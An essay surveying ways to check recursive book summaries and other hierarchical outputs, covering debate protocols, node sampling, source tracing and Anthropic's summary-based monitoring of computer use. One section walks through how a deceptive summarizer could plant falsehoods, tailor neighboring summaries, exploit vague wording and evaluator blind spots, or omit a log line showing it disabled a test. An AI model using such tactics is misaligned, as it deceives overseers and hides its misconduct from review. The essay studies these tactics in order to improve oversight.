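*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In its protocol, Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, when no majority does. At least 17 of the 66 must be false, so one random pick has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single false one would be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The guarantee now holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

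They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about a subclaim is to ask a human to judge it. For 224 nodes that all have to pass, their bound implies that a checker who may be wrong 5% of the time needs at least 202 node judgments. Choosing nodes more carefully would therefore not fully solve the sampling problem.

### Does the new protocol change the picture?

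Beth Barnes commented on the forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced prover-estimator debate. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break tasks down recursively, and Irving agreed.

Barnes said that the problem had always been to tell sound long arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A judge who ignores every suspicious argument is never fooled but also rejects many true conclusions. Barnes read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Barnes also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post, though the honest debaters in those trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. These comments concern the first version of the paper,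 but the corrected version still requires stability.

For book summaries, how much this matters depends on the claim. A novel might show in a dozen places that Elizabeth has come to love Darcy, so misreading two of them would not change the conclusion. But a mystery may say only once that the colonel faked his death, and any argument for that claim depends on reading that one passage correctly, however carefully the argument is arranged.

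### What checking every node costs, and what it misses

A team can avoid the sampling problem for one book by checking all 224 nodes of its summary tree. At OpenAI's speeds, the leaves take about 13 hours of work. But for a collection 100 times as long as a novel, the leaves alone would take more than 1,300 hours, so a supervisor would have to sample. According to a reply under the 2020 post, the same problem arises in iterated amplification, which Wu and colleagues say their summarizer resembles, because it isn't always possible to tell a tree with an obfuscated breakdown from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

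A bad node in a summary tree is much easier to recognize than a bad range for RSA-2048, though. Comparing a summary with a page of text takes minutes, whereas checking whether a large range of numbers contains one of the two 309-digit factors may be impossible in practice. A second model could therefore read every node and point out the worst one for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gets around the problem in roughly this way, with one debater writing out all the steps and the other pointing to a bad one. In a similar setup, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation with *s* steps the judge needs to read only about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate. This result assumes all-powerful debaters who always find a flaw if one exists.

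Even a perfect critic of this kind can't catch errors that don't come from any one node. A leaf summary that turns a dance into a marriage proposal is a reasonable reading of its passage, and 200 summaries leave out the couple's estrangement, which is the correct choice in each case. Because none of these nodes is flawed, checking all 224 nodes catches no more of these errors than checking ten.

### A summarizer that works to pass the checks

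The errors considered so far have been honest mistakes. Several of the earlier calculations would change if the model wrote its summaries to make evaluators accept a false account of the book.

A deceptive summarizer would tell falsehoods about things that the merges are sure to keep. The estimate that a leaf error has a 1.5% chance of reaching the root wouldn't apply, because it assumed that merging keeps or drops text regardless of content. The summarizer could also adjust the neighboring summaries to fit the falsehood, avoiding the kind of contradictions that exposed the false engagement in *Pride and Prejudice*.

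Checking *m* of the 224 nodes at random would still find a single flaw with probability *m*/224, provided that the supervisor chooses the nodes after the summaries are final and the model can't predict the choice. A supervisor who always checked the opening chapters would miss any flaw elsewhere.

Checking every node would still be a real obstacle to a deceptive summarizer. If support is strict and the evaluators make no mistakes, an unsupported claim can't reach the root, whatever the summarizer intends. But evaluators do make mistakes, and a model working against them would look for the wordings they tend to miss. Saunders and colleagues' labelers overlooked some flaws that people had planted in summaries of short passages. A model could also exploit ambiguity. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters would make a vague statement early on and later claim whichever meaning suited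 them. They responded by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen the later rounds. A summary tree has no such step, so "asks for her hand" can pass at the leaf in one sense and support the next summary in another.

Omission is harder to prevent, because evaluators expect summaries to leave things out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. Legislators voted for them without realizing what they were granting. Someone summarizing such a law could drop the key phrase as a technical detail, and an evaluator without legal training would probably accept the omission. Similarly, an AI system summarizing its own work log could omit the one line recording that it disabled a test.

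How much a model can do this depends on what it knows. OpenAI's summarizer saw about as much at each node as the evaluator did, so unless it remembered the book from training, it couldn't plan a false root summary and prepare the leaves for it. Each node was also rewarded separately, so the model gained nothing from writing a leaf summary that helped a later one pass. Training on longer episodes that covered the whole tree might have improved the book summaries, but it would have removed that protection. A current model that reads the entire novel first could choose the root summary and then write the 223 summaries below it to match.

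In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He thought this would hold if the two models are similar and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a much stronger model. The setup prevents an evaluator from meeting this condition if they see only one node of a tree written by a model that has read the whole book.

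*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing such a model with problems whose answers the tester already knows. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, Bob has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. For a summary tree, the supervisor could insert a passage containing an important fact into the book and check whether the fact reaches the root. The test fails if the model can tell the inserted passage from the original text. One commenter pointed out that the copy of Alice could also say "I don't know", and the reply conceded that the researchers didn't yet know how to make the protocol work.

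## Letting the evaluator go back to the book

An evaluator who sees only one node can't tell that Elizabeth's partner wants a dance, because the lines that show this are elsewhere in the novel. The obvious remedy is to let the evaluator look them up.

### The version OpenAI described but did not build

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe another way to define the labelers' task. A labeler would judge a node's summary as a summary of the whole stretch of the book below that node, instead of comparing it with the node's direct inputs. The lower summaries would only be an aid, and the labeler could open the original text when needed.

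The stretch of the book that the evaluator would read grows quickly with each level, from a page or two at a leaf to about 40,000 tokens at a second merge and the entire novel at the root. A judgment at the root would therefore cover the whole book summary. The reward model would learn to score that summary, as the team wanted, whereas under the actual rule it learned to score only the last step.

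Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers check the source when their inputs were contradictory or confusing might have limited the accumulation of errors. For example, if a leaf summary mixes up two brothers, the labeler at the merge step can check the book instead of having to accept the error.

Going back to the book might help with coverage too. In the invented novel, every passage gives 10% of its text to a couple growing apart. Across a group of 12 passages, the estrangement fills 720 tokens and no single event fills more than 108. A labeler who read all 12 would see at the first merge that the summary had left out the main subject. But a labeler who opens the book only "when needed" would probably not notice the omission, because leaf summaries that never mention the couple give no reason to look. Reading everything at every level would mean reading the novel four times, which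 would take about 48 hours per book at the labelers' pace.

The team gave practical reasons for starting with the simpler rule. Their models' input window was too small to hold the book text covered by even one first-level merge. Letting the evaluator go back to the book would also have complicated their infrastructure and made the labelers' work somewhat harder. Several models can now read a whole novel at once, so input length is no longer an obstacle.

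### Giving the merges some of the source text

In 2025, Ou and Lapata brought source text back into the tree, but for the summarizer rather than the evaluator. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and cut each text into 8,000-token pieces. They summarized 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000.

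They chose excerpts in three ways:

- *Extract*: a separate model picks out up to 20 key sentences.
- *Retrieve*: a search program uses the summary as its query and returns the best-matching passages of about 100 tokens.
- *Cite*: the summarizer cites numbered passages as it writes, and the program keeps the ones it cites most often.

The merges then received either the excerpts together with the summaries or the excerpts alone. Ou and Lapata scored the results with several automatic measures. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports a summary. PRISMA splits the summary and an expert's summary into small facts and measures how far the two sets match. Both run from 0 to 100. The larger model's scores on books were:

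| What the merges received | Support from the source (AlignScore) | Match with the expert's facts (PRISMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Extracted sentences only | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieved passages only | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cited passages only | 78.4 | 21.8 |

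Adding extracted sentences to the summaries raised agreement with the expert by 3.4 points on books and 1.5 on court documents, while adding cited passages lowered it on both.

Dropping the summaries altogether had a much larger effect. The model that merged only cited passages had the best support from the source but the worst match with the expert, so a supervisor who checked only support would have chosen the summaries that missed the most. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes, because an original passage uses many words to describe one event. Letting the smaller model merge 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages at a time instead of 8,000 raised its match on books only from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 it reached with passages and summaries together.

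They also checked the claims in the larger model's summaries of one novel by hand. With extracted sentences added, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging. Those percentages fit 16 and 13 claims out of 22, so the difference may be just three claims.

The excerpts can't restore everything a tree loses. Higher merges take their excerpts from those kept at lower nodes, so no merge goes back to the full text. Retrieval also searches for what the summary already mentions, so it doesn't help if the summary left out the estrangement.

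All of this changes how a system writes summaries, and nobody in the study judged individual nodes. It could still help someone judging a merge, because an excerpt given to the merge is one of its direct inputs. A labeler who saw "Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand" next to Austen's lines about the dancing could check the summary against them without special permission to consult the novel.

### Following one claim down to its passage

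An evaluator can also use an ordinary tree as an index to the book. Suppose the root summary says that Clara wants revenge on her brother. The evaluator looks in the summaries directly below it for the milder line behind that claim, repeats this at each level down to a leaf summary, and then reads the passage it summarizes.

This takes one node per level, or four of the 224 in a typical tree. The evaluator reads at most about 5,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the novel, which takes about 20 minutes at the labelers' pace. In the node judgments, each small exaggeration passed because an evaluator compared it only with the line just below. Comparing the claim at the top directly with the book's text at the bottom lets the evaluator see the total exaggeration.

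Checking a whole summary this way takes more reading. Twenty claims from 20 different parts of the book could require the evaluator to read every summary in the tree (about 30,600 tokens) plus 20 passages, about a third of the novel's length in total.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) at Microsoft Research automated this search in *VeriTrail*. A language model takes a claim from the final summary, selects the sentences one level down that strongly support or contradict it, and gives a verdict. It then does the same with the texts from which those sentences were summarized, and so on down to the source.

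The search can follow several branches, because a claim may combine facts from different places. For example, "The company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its move into healthcare" might rest on three summaries, none of which supports it alone. The model selects sentences by number, and the program ignores any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. When it reaches the original text, the model reads the full passage around each selected sentence, which avoids some of the trouble that Ought's judges had with short quotes.

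If the verdict is negative, the search widens to the inputs of everything it has just checked, in case the model missed evidence. The user decides how many negative verdicts in a row end the search.

To test the method, Metropolitansky and Larson made new summary trees for 22 novels from the FABLES project and kept every intermediate summary. They extracted 734 claims from the final summaries. About half restated something that a FABLES reader had already approved, and they labeled the others by hand. After they set aside claims with an inconclusive verdict, the percentages they report fit 96 unsupported claims and 609 supported ones, which gives these counts:

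| Checker | Unsupported claims caught, of 96 | Supported claims wrongly rejected, of 609 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, stopping at the first negative verdict (GPT-4o) | 83 | 105 |
| Tracing, stopping after three in a row (GPT-4o) | 68 | 22 |
| 15 retrieved passages of the book (GPT-4o) | 67 | 102 |
| The entire book (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 30 | 59 |
| The entire book (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 17 | 8 |

The top row applies the weakest-link rule along a path, so a claim must pass at every level. This catches the most errors but also rejects a sixth of the good claims. Allowing three negative verdicts in a row removes most of these false alarms but misses 15 more errors. The 28 errors that remain are still more than one per summary.

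The models that read the entire book were different from the one used for tracing, which weakens that comparison. Retrieval is a fairer comparison because it used the same model as tracing. It caught almost as many errors as tracing but raised nearly five times as many false alarms.

Tracing also shows roughly where an error entered the tree. If the upper summaries support a claim but the book doesn't, the model probably introduced the error lower down, and a careful evaluator at the root would have accepted the claim. The 22 trees provide much of what is needed to test directly whether a bad root summary can have sound nodes, but people labeled only the final claims, so someone would still have to judge the nodes.

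The search can't find omissions, because it has to start from a claim in the summary. A summary of Obama's memoir that never mentions his presidency could pass on every claim it makes. An evaluator could instead pick a passage from the book and follow it up through the summaries to see where its content was dropped. But a summary should leave out most of a novel, and the evaluator would need to know the rest of the book to judge whether a particular omission matters.

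Tracing also can't verify a claim that something never happens, such as that Edith never learns of the forged will, because there is no single passage to trace it to.

Tracing also doesn't help when a later chapter changes the meaning of the passage. The evaluator would trace "The colonel drowns" to chapter 3, which describes the drowning. NoCha, a collection of true and false claims about recent novels, includes a real example from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. According to the reader who explained the claim, the object is actually the cure for a poisoning. If a summary called it a key, the evaluator would presumably find a passage that does the same and approve the summary.

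### Anthropic's two-level summaries of computer use

Anthropic has also used a system that includes going back to the original record. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), describe how the company watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test, or part of a fraud in which thousands of clicks make an advertisement look popular, and a reviewer can't tell which from a single request.

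A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the interaction sometimes contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A second summary covers up to hundreds of interactions, usually all by one user. It describes the pattern of use, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. Anthropic uses the level of harm to decide which users its staff should look at.

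This design can catch a pattern that no single interaction shows. The click is the main event in its interaction, so every summary records it and the repetition is visible one level up. The tree for the invented novel could not do this because the estrangement was a minor part of every passage. Similarly, if a user hid one small harmful step in each of 200 long, ordinary jobs, the summaries might drop it every time.

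Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the original prompts and responses, which came from both real use and deliberate tests by Anthropic. Allowing for minor flaws, they rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. At those rates, a report on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 summaries that were too inaccurate and about six that were too incomplete.

Reports on a user's overall pattern are harder to check because they contain more inference. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample, a kind of check that Ought's judges never had, matters because the model chose the citations, and its choices will tend to fit its conclusion.

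A user whose report looks harmless doesn't get this treatment. Sumers and colleagues describe no routine human review of use that the summaries don't flag, and they say such review would raise privacy concerns and be impractical at that scale. They measured the system's precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments, so a harmful user no reviewer looked at would not count as a miss. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that examine single prompts, may catch some of these users.

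Besides giving the summarizer a list of known harms, Anthropic tells it to flag anything overtly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that the list didn't exactly cover. But people trying to evade the monitor have a reason to write prompts that mislead the summarizer, which is why Anthropic doesn't publish the summarizer's instructions. The 96% and 98% figures don't show how often such prompts would work.

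### When one model can read the whole book

If a model can read the whole novel and judge the summary directly, a supervisor might skip the tree.

NoCha was one of the earliest careful tests of that idea. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) reports that people who had read the books found the task easy, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%.

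*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best-scoring model as of February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, labeled both claims correctly in 67.4% of pairs. It got at least one claim wrong in each of the other pairs, so it mislabeled at least 16% of the claims.

Pham and colleagues also trained small models on claims that a language model had written from chapter outlines and summaries of older novels. The best of them rose from 28% to 76% on new claims of the same kind, but reached only 32% on the claims that NoCha's readers had written. They say this is likely because readers' claims depend on details that the outlines leave out. So a checker can do well on claims drawn from a condensed version of a book and still fail on claims about the missing details, which are what a supervisor most needs it to notice.

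Claims about themes are a harder test. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave models an entire novel and a passage of literary criticism with one quotation missing, and asked them to supply the quotation. Even the stronger models struggled with subtle literary cues, and the researchers conclude that the task requires interpretation, not just a long input window.

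Current models are considerably stronger than any of these, so the scores don't show what a model could do today. In the more recent *LongNovel* results, from 2026, the best checker still gave the wrong verdict on about one long text in six. On this evidence, an evaluator who hasn't read the book shouldn't accept a bare "this summary is accurate" from a checker.

A model's complaint about a summary is much easier to use than its approval. If the model objects that the summary omits Obama's presidency and points to the chapters about it, a person can confirm the omission in minutes. Tracing can't catch omissions like this. An approval gives a person nothing short to check, because it means that no passage in the book contradicts the summary.

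But the complaint is less useful if it cites the wrong part of the book. Pham and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet whole novels and asked it to write claims and cite the chapters that supported them. It cited the wrong chapters for 28.9% of 52 claims, compared with 4.6% of 66 claims when it worked from chapter-by-chapter outlines. Dividing the book helped here, even though the model could read all of it, because the outlines showed which chapters events happened in.

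NoCha's scoring rule suggests a simple way to test approvals without knowing the book. The evaluator can take a sentence from the summary, write a version that contradicts it and submit the two separately. If the model calls both true or both false, its verdict on that sentence can't be relied on. A model that has consistently misread the novel would still pass, and so might one that makes the same mistakes as the summarizer. Pham and colleagues used one company's model to write their claims and another's to check them, so that a model would be less likely to favor its own work.

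Some collections are too large even for these models. Metropolitansky and Larson also tested claims about 1,479 news articles totaling 1.19 million tokens. GPT-4.1 Mini could fit only about 80% of them at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro could fit them all but rejected more than half of the supported claims, while tracing with GPT-4o rejected about 3%. But tracing missed 44% of the unsupported claims, compared with 30% for Gemini.
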